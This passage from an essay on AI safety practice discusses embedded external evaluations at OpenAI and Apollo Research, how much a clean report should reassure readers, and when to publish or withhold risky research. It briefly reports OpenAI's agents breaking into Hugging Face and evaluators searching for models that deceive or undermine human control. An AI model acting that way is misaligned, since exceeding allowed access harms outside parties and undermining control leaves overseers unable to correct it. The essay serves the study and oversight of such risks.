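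OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. In November the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a defined scope (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI had done this much voluntarily.

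Embedded assessments vary a lot in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, testing and use inside the company.

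Apollo Research had already argued for such access. Its chief executive is Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote about publishing interpretability research. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such evaluations, but the example supports it.

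The less evaluators were able to examine, the less a reassuring report should change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a 27% chance that a company's safeguards have a serious flaw. Evaluators can look in 40% of the places where it might be, and would notice it there 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 19%. If they could look everywhere, it would fall to 4%. Readers can make this adjustment only if they know what the evaluators could not examine. Apollo Research therefore insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which it calls "meta-transparency".

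This approach would take too much work for most of the ideas that safety researchers worry about. Apollo's pilot alone will take six people four months, or two years of one person's work. A lone researcher with a flagged idea needs a much quicker check, such as an afternoon spent searching the literature and talking to a knowledgeable colleague.

### Applying the same signs to doing nothing

Before people let a warning sign stop an action, they should also apply it to the alternatives, including doing nothing and keeping the work secret. The standard of evidence should be the same for each option. For example, if people flag publishing because it could backfire, they should also flag secrecy if it could backfire.

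A safety group might withhold a paper because publishing it could bring dangerous AI closer to release before anyone knows how to control it. But secrecy could have the same result by slowing down the researchers who are working on control. Secrecy could also put power in the wrong hands. Conjecture's policy, for example, gave only one person a full view of the company's research. If the same warning sign applies to both publishing and withholding, the group has to compare how likely and how large the two harms are.

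The test can also reveal a default that nobody has justified. Most new ideas come with no strong evidence either way, so the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. Soares's rule of withholding alignment insights until someone proves them harmless would keep nearly all of them private, while the four conditions would allow nearly all of them to be shared.

The threshold should also account for what happens if nobody acts. People sometimes measure B and H from today's situation and forget that things may get worse without the action. If doing nothing would make things worse by *C*, the threshold becomes (B + C) / (B + H). When H is 3B and C is 0.2B, the threshold is 30%, so the flagged action should go ahead. But if B and H were already measured against what would happen without the action, they include this decline, and adding C would count it twice.

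One option can be more dangerous than another even when the same warning sign, such as irreversibility, applies to both. Publishing instructions for making a pandemic virus can't be undone, and vaccine researchers can't recover the time they would lose without them. But publication could kill millions of people, while secrecy might delay a few laboratories that could ask for the instructions in private.
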